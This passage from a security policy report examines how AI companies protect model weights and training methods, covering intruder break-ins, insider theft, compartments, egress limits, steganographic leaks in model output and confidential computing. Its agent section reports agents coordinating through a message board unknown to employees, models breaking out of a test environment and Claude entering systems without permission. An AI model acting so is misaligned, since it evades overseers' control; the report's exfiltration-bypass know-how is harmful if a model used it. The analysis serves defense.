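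Skilled intruders are probably both more likely to reach the weights and harder to notice, so known break-ins probably understate how often a takeover of shared systems leads to theft. Suppose 20 intruders take over shared systems at AI companies and five of them go on to steal weights. If the companies notice 12 of the 15 who got no further but only one of the five who succeeded, theft will seem to follow one takeover in 13, when the real figure is one in four.

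The record is also skewed in the other direction, because a blocked attack usually leaves only a log entry that no company publishes. The published cases therefore leave out much of the evidence that separation works. The intruders' goals also matter, because stealing model weights can mean moving far more data. At perhaps 100 kilobytes each, the State Department's 60,000 emails would come to 6 gigabytes, while the weights alone of a 70-billion-weight model take up about 140 gigabytes, and frontier models are probably larger. Getting that much data out unnoticed is a separate problem, and none of these intruders is known to have solved it.

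None of the five cases is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by lateral movement. They are weak evidence of how often takeovers of shared systems give intruders access to weights, because few of these intruders seem to have been looking for them.

First reports also tend to understate what happened. Microsoft in January 2024 and Fireworks in October 2026 both said they had no evidence of access to particular systems, but later found some. OpenAI published its statement about TanStack in the same month as the attack, so its reassurances deserve a little caution, though nothing since has contradicted them.

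A company may also close its investigation long before the intruders use what they took. If Microsoft's suspicion is correct, the group that entered through the Affirmed engineer's device in 2021 waited about two years before it forged its first known token. If an AI company found an intruder in its login system today and saw that its weights were untouched, it could not conclude that its next training run was safe.

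## Can staff and knowledge be kept apart?

The intruders in those cases had to steal or forge access that employees already have. An employee who works on several projects has access to all of them and carries what he learns on one to the next. A company that protects one training run more than the others therefore has to decide who may move between projects and what they may take with them.

Staff constantly work across projects because few of them have the necessary skills. At the imaginary company with the 20,000-chip cluster, all four projects rely on the same engineers to write and maintain the software that spreads a model across thousands of chips. When the frontier run exposes a fault in that software, they fix it in the shared code, so the speech team gets the fix too. They are also on call when any run stops. To keep them on one run, the company would have to hire a second team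 or leave the other projects without help.

Suppose six of the 30 named people on the frontier run also maintain this shared code. The speech team officially has no access to the frontier run, but these six work with both teams, on the same laptops and often in the same chat channels. An attacker targeting the frontier run can approach them through whichever project has weaker security.

### How many people may handle the weights

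One way to reduce this risk is to give fewer people access to the weights. For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. Some said that the number of people with access should be in the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or infeasible.

The risk of theft rises with the number of people who have access to the weights. As a rough illustration, suppose each person has a 0.1 percent chance per year (an invented figure) of stealing them, whether out of greed, out of anger or under threat. With 30 people, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^30, or about 3 percent a year. With 300 people it is 26 percent, and with 1,000 it is 63 percent.

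The calculation treats everyone as equally and independently likely to steal, but a spy agency chooses its targets. It can study 30 people more easily than 300, and each of the 30 is worth more effort, so a short list probably helps less than calculated. However, a security team can also vet and watch 30 people much more closely.

Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as access. RAND points out that most uses of weights don't require the ability to read the whole file. A company can let hundreds of people run and test a model through interfaces that resist copying, while a few dozen handle the files themselves. But that count leaves out the people who administer the machines and those who write the code that loads the weights. Adding administrators alone brings the imaginary company's list from 30 to about 50. The SL5 Task Force proposes having someone other than the programmer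 check and sign the loading code.

Limiting access to a short list of people is also much less practical for knowledge than for weights. According to RAND, many more people need to know a model's architecture than need its weights, including researchers looking for improvements and engineers making the model run efficiently.

### Information tenting at OpenAI

OpenAI's "information tenting" is the strongest public example of an AI company separating its own staff by project. The Financial Times reported on it in July 2025, citing unnamed people close to the company. According to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, the changes began in the summer of 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025.

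A tent is effectively a list of people who may know about a project. While OpenAI was developing o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, only people on the project's list could discuss it in shared office spaces. The company also began to require fingerprint scans for some areas, kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet, blocked connections to outside networks unless someone had explicitly approved them, and vetted staff more strictly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

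Some employees found the early rules almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. Presumably someone who needed a single detail had to join the whole project or go without it. OpenAI has since refined the system. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, though neither article gives a figure for the slowdown.

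It is harder to tell whether tenting made theft less likely, because none of these accounts describes a theft that it prevented or failed to prevent. Tenting also could not have stopped the distillation that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of, because a rival who trains a model on ChatGPT's answers needs an OpenAI account, not a source inside the company.

Tenting also works only for a limited time. It may well have kept the method behind o1 secret until launch, but after that anyone could see that the model reasoned before answering. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the concept of reasoning models as their example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer.

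The security of the weights depends heavily on who administered the machines, which the accounts leave out. Secrecy in the office doesn't limit an administrator's access. The offline computers would help, but only for work that OpenAI did on them.

### What a Google engineer took

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, illustrates what ordinary staff access can allow. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During those months he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup and began founding his own AI company in China. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

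Ding worked on software that made GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip, more efficient at machine learning, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026). Besides GPUs, the files described the AI chips that Google designs itself, the network cards in its supercomputers, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. An engineer who tunes GPU software might need to know some of this, but probably not all of it.

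A higher security tier for one of Google's training runs would have done little to protect the trade secrets that the Justice Department lists. They describe the infrastructure that Google uses to train and serve its large models, so they were not specific to any one run, and they do not include model weights.

The theft also involved very little data. At about 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages of text come to roughly 6 megabytes, less than a ten-thousandth of the size of a large model's weights. A company could cap outgoing data tightly enough to stop its weights from leaving without stopping a theft the size of Ding's.

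A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but upheld the trade-secret counts. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government. On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

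In the August ruling, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Yet Ding kept it up for about 11 months. An employee spying for an intelligence agency would presumably choose files more carefully and know more about what sets off alarms. This was one employee at one company several years ago, and Google may have tightened its controls since. But an insider like Ding is only an OC3 attacker on RAND's scale, and some companies don't claim to stop every such insider. Anthropic's ASL-3, for instance, doesn't claim to protect against employees who have standing access to the weights.

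### Methods that fit in a conversation

Ding had to copy files, but staff can take much of what an AI company knows without copying any. In their July 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's security levels from weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They drew on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts.

Weights are a file, and from SL2 upward RAND calls for keeping that file on servers and off laptops, which rules out whole categories of attack. A company can't confine a training method in the same way, because the method may exist in code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who developed it, and a thief needs only one of these. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that completely isolating insights is extremely difficult and may be infeasible.

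Even the most valuable insights can be easy to steal. Experts at the workshop said that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal, but an engineer who remembers the main idea may be able to rebuild it.

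Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights. Six are specific to insights, including drawing people out in conversation, looking over someone's shoulder and learning from former employees. The experts rated human sources as the most worrying category. They also thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, because success depends less on the attacker's skill than on the company's carelessness.

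A higher tier therefore gives only limited protection to a run whose methods are shared. Suppose the imaginary company tests a new training method on its small chat model, then uses it for the frontier run. The frontier run is at SL3, but the code for the method is also in the chat model's repository at SL2, so a thief will take it from there.

He still won't have the frontier weights. A criminal gang couldn't use the method, since it has no cluster to train on, but a government with large data centers could use it to train a comparable model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years old needs eight times as much computing as the leader to reach the same performance. A run that costs the leader $100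 million would cost that developer about $800 million, and stolen methods could remove most of the difference.

A company that guards its weights to keep a model out of a government's hands therefore has to worry about its methods too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge into compartments, which become stricter at each level:

| Level for insights | How the company divides knowledge | What this means for staff |
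| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it | Security training, and set procedures for people who leave |
| 3 | Formal compartments with code names, access lists and their own secrecy agreements | No personal devices for AI research; software looks for unusual behavior |
| 4 | Encryption separates the compartments, which share few or no resources | Remote work only from approved places; strict rules on foreign travel |
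| 5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments, and each has its own suppliers | No remote work, and possibly housing on site |

OpenAI's project lists resemble a level 3 measure, while fingerprint scanners and offline computers first appear at level 4. But a company can have some level 4 measures without reaching level 4.

Compartments are attractive mainly because they limit the damage any one person can do. A spy hired into one compartment learns only one part of the work. At level 4, even a privileged user in one compartment can't read another compartment's files, so the imaginary administrator could not reach the frontier run that way. Level 4 also bans shared resources, which would remove most of the dependencies that make per-run tiers weak.

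Keeping staff and knowledge apart would make research harder. At level 5, the six engineers who maintain shared code could not work as they do now, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. A problem like Lablup's storage bottleneck, which no single team could have diagnosed, would take longer to find. The experts mostly agreed that the strictest measures would be very expensive and that strong protection required them, but they disagreed about whether protecting the insights was worth the expense.

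Partial measures seem more practical for most companies. A large codebase is easier to guard than an idea, and some insights stay valuable for only weeks before someone else finds them. A company could reserve its strictest compartments for a few recent methods that would be hard for others to discover on their own, and accept that the rest will leak.

### AI agents as shared staff

These compartments are designed mainly for people, but in some places people no longer do most of the work. By OpenAI's figures, its research organization had 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday in August 2026, so agents contributed about three-quarters of the total effort. That effort includes more than writing code, so the agents' share of the code could be higher or lower.

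Like the engineers, agents work across projects and need accounts to do so. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, a guide for developers, warns that code written by an agent can use the files, credentials and network available in its environment. If an administrator at the imaginary company starts an agent with his own permissions, the agent can do everything the thief did with the stolen credentials.

An agent can also leak knowledge by accident, without misusing any account. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to most of a company's code might reveal compartmentalized information to someone who isn't cleared for it. For example, an engineer on the speech team who just wants to know why a training job keeps stalling could get an answer that describes a method from the frontier run.

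In some ways, though, agents are easier to keep apart than people. A company can start a new copy of an agent for each task, give it an account that opens only that project, record every file it reads, and shut it down afterward. An engineer who spends an afternoon in a tent remembers what they saw for years. This advantage disappears if the company trains its next model on its own code and research documents, because every copy of that model, including those that serve the public, may then know the methods. From level 2 upward, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want companies to control the use of insights as training data.

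Copies of one model also tend to have the same weaknesses. A hidden instruction that tricks one agent into running hostile code will probably work on many others, whichever project they are on. Two-party approval of changes to shared code also gives less protection when the reviewer is another copy of the model that wrote the change than when the reviewer is a person.

Companies do restrict their agents. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company runs its own coding agent, Codex, in a sandbox, a closed-off space where the agent can read files but write only in set locations. Codex can connect to expected destinations, needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and gets web pages from OpenAI's stored copies. Such controls are fairly recent. Wiesen, an engineer on the Codex team, recalls that in September 2025 Codex for Windows had no sandbox, so users had to approve nearly every command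 or let the agent run anything.

These limits cover what an agent can change and where it can send data. An agent can still learn about any project whose files it can read, so a company that wants to compartmentalize its agents has to restrict their read access separately. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban AI coding assistants that don't run locally. An AI company could comply by running its own model inside each compartment, but every compartment would then hold a copy of that model's weights.

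Separate permissions may not stop agents from sharing knowledge if they can find a place to leave messages. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's agents worked together for months by leaving notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. This happened before the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. Any storage that two agents can both reach could serve the same purpose, even if the company has assigned them to different projects.

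Until that summer, OpenAI monitored mainly the workloads it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. In August it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as its Sol model, and to every use of Astra with tools. The monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work it covers. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

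Responding within an hour may be fast enough to interrupt an agent that is copying weights through a slow connection. But an agent could send out a description of a training method in less than a second, so to protect its methods a company has to rely mainly on limiting what each agent can read and where it can connect.

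## Can weights stay safe when the systems around them are compromised?

A frontier model's weights are too large to steal quickly, whereas training methods, emails and source code are small enough to send out through almost any connection. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes a defense based on this difference. If a company strictly limits uploads from the machines that hold its weights, an attacker who completely controls those machines might still be unable to steal the weights.

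The case for securing the whole organization depends on how often an intruder in a shared system can get from there to the weights. A control that kept the weights safe even when the systems around them were compromised would weaken that case. The two candidates are egress limits, which restrict the data that can leave a system, and confidential computing, in which the chip keeps the weights hidden from the machine's own administrators.

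### How long the weights take to leave

The time a thief needs is the size of the weights divided by the speed of the connection. The table assumes weights of 2 terabytes (2 trillion bytes).

| Limit on outgoing data | Whole file | Compressed to a quarter | Compressed to a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 MB per second | 5.6 hours | 1.4 hours | 33 minutes |
| 1 MB per second | 23 days | 5.8 days | 2.3 days |
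| 100 kB per second | 231 days | 58 days | 23 days |
| 5 percent of the weights per year (about 3 kB per second) | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |

A thief could realistically compress the weights to a quarter of their size, because developers often store each weight in 16 bits and, as RAND points out, versions with 4 bits per weight still perform decently. RAND adds that a thief might not need the whole file, since many models consist of semi-independent parts and a quarter of the weights might already be dangerous. It therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size. The bottom row shows the limit RAND suggests for SL4, which applies to all of a protected setup's connections combined and relies on hardware, such as cables that can't carry more.

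The delay is useful only if someone notices the theft in time. At 100 MB per second, a thief can start after the staff go home and finish before they return. At 100 kB per second, he has to stay hidden for months, or longer if he stays below the limit to avoid attention.

RAND also suggests a way for researchers to run any code they like on the weights at SL3. The weights sit on a server that limits each approved researcher's output to, for example, 1 GB a month. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need 167 years to copy 2 terabytes. But RAND's example allows up to 50 such accounts, and a thief who controls the login system could use them all at once. Copying the whole file would then take 40 months, or four months for a version a tenth of the size. The protection from the quotas therefore still depends partly on the company's shared login system, unless a separate limit covers all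 the accounts together. RAND suggests such a limit, set at less than 1 percent of the weights per year. If all 50 researchers used their full quotas, they would exceed it thirtyfold.

### Traffic the company can't cut

A company can't set its limit on outbound data below what it needs to send out, and a public service needs to send out a lot. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text compression can help secure model weights*, estimate that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about 1 terabyte. A limit just high enough for the text would therefore delay a thief by about a day. A reader commenting on the post estimated 1 to 10 terabytes for both a data center's daily text output and the weights, which also gives about a day if the two are equal.

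Companies need spare capacity on their connections for busy periods, and a thief can use it to copy the weights. If ordinary traffic takes up 40 percent of the limit, the thief can use the other 60 percent without causing any requests to fail. A thief who used the whole connection would cut off every customer, and somebody would notice.

Rinberg and colleagues propose compressing legitimate traffic so that the company can lower the limit. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If copies of the same small model run on both sides of the boundary, the sender only has to transmit enough data to show where the text differs from the model's predictions. On two collections of real chatbot conversations, this reduced the text to about a tenth of its size when the small model was adapted to the topic. Model weights don't compress nearly as well. With 1 terabyte of text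 a day, the limit could fall from about 12 MB per second to 1.2, and stealing 2 terabytes of weights would take 20 days instead of two. A thief who shrank the weights to a quarter of their size would still need five days.

Rinberg and colleagues also tried a more extreme method. Claude Haiku, a small model, attempts a problem outside the boundary and asks ten yes-or-no questions, which the larger Claude Opus answers from inside. A copy of Haiku inside the boundary can reproduce the questions, so only the ten one-bit answers need to leave. This closed 23 to 72 percent of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. Customers who pay for Opus wouldn't accept the remaining gap, and the researchers say the method isn't ready for production.

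Splitting traffic among data centers doesn't slow a thief whose stolen account works at all of them. If ten sites each serve a tenth of the customers, each can have a limit on outgoing data a tenth as high. But each site has a full copy of the weights, so the thief can copy a different tenth from each and finish as quickly as if one site served everyone.

Training also sends data between sites, and a bandwidth limit can't be used to distinguish those transfers from theft. Weights that take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each come with checkpoints of about 14 terabytes, because a checkpoint also includes everything needed to continue the run. Sending one checkpoint a day to another site takes 162 MB per second, and at that rate the weights alone could be copied out in under three and a half hours. An undated Anthropic job advertisement describes a network that carries both inference traffic (requests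 and answers) between regions and research teams' checkpoint transfers. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* points out that bandwidth limits apply only to how much data moves and how fast, and that examining the content takes other equipment.

A company that trains a model across two sites can put both inside one security boundary, but then it has to protect the link between them, and a thief at either site can reach the weights. It can instead make an exception that lets checkpoints pass between the sites, but a thief will try to disguise a stolen copy as a checkpoint. Or it can keep each run at a single site, which is the approach the SL5 Task Force's draft takes for its weight enclaves.

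RAND describes a "heated debate" among its experts about limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits extremely useful and compatible with ordinary work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to it. They may have had different systems in mind. A research environment that sends out graphs and test scores can work with a very low limit, but a data center that serves millions of customers can't, at least without much better compression.

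### One limit for four projects

An egress limit protects only what is inside the boundary where the company sets it. A limit at the edge of a cluster covers every run on that cluster but no copies of the weights elsewhere, so it applies to the cluster rather than to one run or the whole company.

Suppose the imaginary company's frontier run needs to send out only 100 kB per second of measurements, while the speech team sends audio files to its partners at up to 20 MB per second. If all four projects share one boundary, the spam filter gets protection it doesn't need, and the limit has to be at least 20 MB per second, which would let an attacker copy out the frontier weights in 28 hours. With a boundary of its own, the frontier run could have a limit of 100 kB per second, and the same theft would take 231 days.

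A separate boundary helps only if all the weights are behind it. If the frontier run saves its checkpoints to storage that the whole cluster uses, a thief can copy them from the speech team's machines without facing the boundary's lower transfer limit. The thief could also carry the weights out on a pocket-sized drive that holds 2 terabytes, so RAND's SL4 bans phones, laptops and USB sticks near the protected setup.

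### Anthropic's limits so far

Anthropic has said more than any other developer about using egress limits. When it introduced them in May 2025, as part of ASL-3, it called them preliminary and more experimental than its other controls. At first they helped mainly because setting them up forced the company to find out how data left its systems, which helped it detect intruders. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing weights without detection would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems significantly. The limits of May 2025 evidently did not meet that standard. Anthropic said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

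In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed only that the limits make theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. It still excluded state attackers with new techniques, who are among the most likely to compromise everything around the weights.

According to updates to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic was skeptical in May that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, about when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October 19 it had built prototypes and run real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, though it had not added matching physical security. It said it planned to run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future". It has published neither the productivity loss nor the level of its current limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a thief would need.

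### Small thefts under a low limit

A thief who controls the servers can hide data in ordinary answers by steering which of several plausible words the model chooses. To catch this, a company can have a trusted machine rerun some requests with the same seed, a number that determines the model's random choices, and compare the results. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests combining such checks with egress limits and a rule that every message leaving the server must match an incoming request.

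The method in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) updates its result after every answer while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a set level. In tests on four models, it quickly caught every simulated attacker who didn't know the seed. Some attackers who knew the seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token had not set off an alarm after 250 answers.

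Leaking 2 terabytes of weights at 0.03 bits per token would take more than 500 trillion tokens. A service that produces 1 terabyte of text a day, or about 250 billion tokens, would need nearly six years to leak that much. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or 34 in each of 250 answers. If the thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a backup outside the boundary, the key is all he needs. Egress limits therefore protect the weights only if the company keeps every copy behind the limit or keeps the keys somewhere the thief can't reach.

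By October 2026 Anthropic had a prototype that checks whether answers on its public service come from a specific set of weights. It had also started signing all model output that passes between its internal systems to detect tampering. The signing had so far revealed one harmless fault.

### Weights that only the chip can read

Companies routinely encrypt weights on disk and while sending them over a network. But a chip can't calculate with encrypted numbers in the ordinary way, so the server usually decrypts the weights before passing them to the chip. Anyone who controls the server's operating system can then read them from memory.

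Confidential computing moves the decryption into the chip. A typical design, close to what Thiergart and colleagues require for chips in the SL5 draft, works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which the chip uses to prove its identity.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware (the chip's built-in software) and records what it has loaded.
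3. The chip signs this record and sends it to a service that controls access to the weights. This step is called attestation.
4. If the record matches an approved configuration, the service sends the decryption key in a form that only this chip can open.
5. The server passes the encrypted weights to the chip. The chip blocks the server from part of its own memory and decrypts the weights there.
6. The chip runs only code that the company has signed, and encrypts the data it sends to other chips or back through the server.

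The server's administrator sees only encrypted data. This would stop the thief in the imaginary company. He could still submit a job with the stolen credentials, but the chip would run it only if he also got someone to sign his code.

In 2024 RAND thought that confidential computing for AI chips was not yet ready for production, and in March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection and code checks both depend on a secure area in the server's main processor, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights on the AI chip. The manufacturers also don't claim that their designs withstand physical attacks, which could come from data center technicians or anyone who can bribe or impersonate one.

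Signed code can also leak weights. Suppose one approved operation copies numbers from one part of the chip's memory to another, and a second sends a block of memory out as results. Each is harmless alone, but an attacker who controls the server could call them in an order that sends out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues see two promising remedies. A research design called Ascend-CC has the chip check that operations run in an approved order, without relying on the main processor. Alternatively, a company could allow only large, single programs that it has verified as a whole. Chip features take years to develop, so AI developers need to press manufacturers for them while the chips are still being designed.

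Training fits this scheme less well than serving a finished model. RAND's condition is that the code in the protected area can output only the model's answers, which is reasonable for one program that rarely changes. A training run must regularly write out its weights as checkpoints, encrypted so that only other approved chips can open them. As the ByteDance figures showed, jobs load those checkpoints onto many arrangements of chips for evaluation and further training, and each new arrangement needs permission to get the key. Researchers also change their code constantly. If signers must approve dozens of changes a day, a thief's best chance may be to get his own change approved among them.

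### Who can change the settings

With both controls, security depends on trusting the few people who can alter the control rather than the many who administer servers. How the company sets up each control determines whether those few are independent of the rest of the company.

| Setting | Who can change it | What else they may affect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Egress limit in a router's software | Network administrators | The company's other routers |
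| Egress limit built into cables or simple hardware | People who can enter the room, and whoever approves their work | Other runs in the same building |
| List of approved code | Reviewers and holders of the signing keys | Other projects, if they share one signing system |
| Decryption keys | Administrators of the key service, and people with emergency access | Every model whose keys the service holds |
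| Chip firmware | The manufacturer | The same chips at its other customers |

A limit on outgoing data is easiest to undo when it is set in software. If a thief can raise it from 1 MB to 100 MB per second, a theft that would have taken 23 days takes less than six hours. Anthropic's advertisement is for an engineer whose duties include changing the settings of routers in live use, though it doesn't say who sets the limits on outgoing data. If ordinary company logins control both the routers and the servers, a thief who takes over the login system can use that access to get past the limit. For code that handles the weights, RAND's SL4 calls for a delay, for example 24 hours, between proposing a change and approving it, so that several people have time to object. The same delay would suit changes to the data limit. Anthropic said in 2025 that it still had to reduce exceptions to its security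 controls, and ways of bypassing them, in general.

Limits built into hardware avoid this problem, because a password can't increase the speed of a cable. A thief then needs someone in the building, so the company has to worry more about technicians and guards than about administrators. In October 2026, Anthropic added a goal for physical security at data centers because it is building more of its own.

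People outside the company may set the boundaries around a model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude got into real systems without permission during testing. It had reached the internet because another organization's test environment was misconfigured.

With confidential computing, the company also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Firmware carries out all the other protections, so anyone who can sign malicious firmware can switch them off. A stolen signing key could threaten every developer that uses the same chips. RAND notes that attackers have repeatedly stolen or abused the keys Microsoft uses to sign software. A developer can examine new firmware before installing it, but it can't use its own signing keys if the chip accepts only the manufacturer's.

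Decryption keys may be harder to protect than the design suggests. RAND's experts said that even well-defended organizations sometimes give a few people "break glass" access to all the encryption keys, for emergencies or legal reasons. Some of these people work in legal departments and know little about security. At SL5, RAND would abolish such access, but then nobody could recover the weights if the company lost the keys. That might be tolerable for a finished model with copies on many approved chips. Few companies would accept the risk in the middle of a training run that has cost $100 million, but a thief could steal any spare key they kept.

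## Securing a run before its capability is known

Limits on outgoing data and locked-down chips protect a model only once a company turns them on, and a training run produces something worth stealing almost immediately. The run Lablup described had nearly ten checkpoint events a day. Tests that show whether a model is dangerous come later, and the slowest take months.

If tests show that a model needs stronger protection, the company can move the weights, replace the encryption keys and cancel old permissions. But it can't get back a checkpoint that a thief has already copied, and it may overlook a stolen login or key that the thief hasn't used yet, as Microsoft may have done before the 2023 email theft.

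An unfinished model is worth less than a finished one, but possibly not much less. A checkpoint from the middle of a run has used half the computing, and better methods make up for that difference in about eight months, according to an estimate cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. The checkpoint should therefore perform roughly as well as the finished model would have if the company had used methods eight months old. This estimate is crude, partly because developers usually adjust the weights in smaller and smaller steps toward the end of a run, so a checkpoint from the middle performs worse than a finished model trained with the same amount of computing. But a thief with a large cluster and the full checkpoint could finish the run.

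### Three months to train, much longer to prepare

Frontier training runs have typically taken about three months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 104 for Mistral Large and 90 for Grok 3. The length of frontier language model runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI calculates that a run of more than about nine months isn't worthwhile, because the company would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. If the trend it measured continues, runs would reach that limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

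Most strong protections take longer than that to put in place.

| What the company needs | Time it takes | Three-month runs it could finish meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An office that meets US rules for secret intelligence work | 12 to 18 months, possibly 24 to 36 under newer rules | 4 to 6, or 8 to 12 |
| A Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee | 227 days | 2 |
| A set of company-wide controls such as ASL-3 | At least seven months | 2 |
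| Security features in a new AI chip | Years | 8 or more |

*Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025), an article in the trade magazine Area Development, puts the cost of building a SCIF at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. SCIFs are the rooms in which the US government and its contractors handle secret intelligence, and the SL5 Task Force bases its Red Zones on the same rules. At those prices, a 10,000-square-foot office would cost at most $10 million, a tenth of the cost of a $100 million training run. The delay in building the office is therefore a bigger problem for an AI company than the price. Self-certification under the Task Force's draft avoids the wait for a government inspector, but the company still has to find vault doors, radio shielding and specialist builders, and Area Development expected the newer rules to make all of these scarcer. Some contractors rent a finished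 SCIF instead, but few are available and they are expensive.

Vetting staff also takes longer than a typical run. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reports 227 days, counting only the fastest 90 percent of cases. The imaginary company has about 50 people who work on its frontier run or administer its machines. If all of them applied on the day a 95-day run began, most would get an answer more than four months after it ended, and about five would probably wait even longer.

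The government has been speeding up the investigation stage of this process. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), the time taken by background investigations for the most sensitive jobs fell from 157 days to 60. But the decision that follows can take longer than the investigation. In an undated ClearanceJobs breakdown of a 243-day wait, officials spent 97 days investigating and 126 deciding. The backlog of investigations also grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, and an AI company that asked the government to vet its staff would join that queue.

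About 80 percent of the government's new workers start after a quick preliminary check, while the full investigation continues. Thiergart and colleagues would let AI companies do something similar, provided they add other controls in the meantime. This gets people to work on time, but it also gives a spy several months on the job before the investigation is finished. Private vetting may be faster than the government's, though it can't draw on the same records.

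Companies rarely publish how long it takes to rebuild their networks and internal controls. The closest figure is the seven months Anthropic took to activate its ASL-3 protections after publishing its plan for them, though many of those controls already existed at the start. Chips take the longest because, as Thiergart and colleagues point out, manufacturers can't add security features once the design has gone to the factory. A company that discovers mid-run that its chips lack a feature will have to wait for a later generation.

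RAND generally advises companies to put one security level fully in place before spending money on the next, because costs rise steeply. It makes an exception for a company that has to climb several levels in a few years. Such a company should identify the higher-level measures that it can't complete quickly and start on them while still working on the lower levels. For the imaginary company, this would mean ordering an SL4 building and starting to vet staff while parts of its cluster are still at SL2.

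### What six months would buy

For the same reason, the SL5 Task Force aims for frontier AI companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, and to have that option by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology gives the goal as three to six months. Either way, companies would have to do the slow work of preparing buildings, chips and a pool of vetted people in advance, but could leave the decision for later. Nevo supports this approach, arguing that building the tools for SL5 doesn't in itself slow AI progress, since nobody has to use them until there is a reason to.

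When Nevo wrote, the United States was still years away from being able to protect AI systems from the most capable states, even if national security had depended on it. The SL5 Task Force's engineers have since begun prototyping. MATS, a research training program, says that Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centers with frontier AI companies. The cost is still uncertain. *After Mythos*, a set of policy proposals from the think tank IAPS, recommends a small trial in which a model runs under advanced security, partly to find out how much such security costs.

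Even if the Task Force reaches its target, putting SL5 in place will take six months, about twice as long as a typical training run. If a company decides on the day a three-month run begins, SL5 takes effect three months after the run ends. If it waits until it has spent a month testing the finished model, the weights will have existed for ten months by the time SL5 protects them. To have SL5 from the first checkpoint, the company has to decide six months before launch, when the model is still a plan and some small experiments. Meeting the target would make the decision easier, because the company would have to forecast only a few months ahead instead of several years, but it would still have to decide before it could test the model.

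The Institute for Security and Technology thought companies would, by default, probably not reach SL5 before their models could automate AI research. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for that capability, over a year before the Task Force's earliest target date. Anthropic recommends SL4 rather than SL5 at that threshold, but SL4 also takes years to prepare.

### Ten runs together

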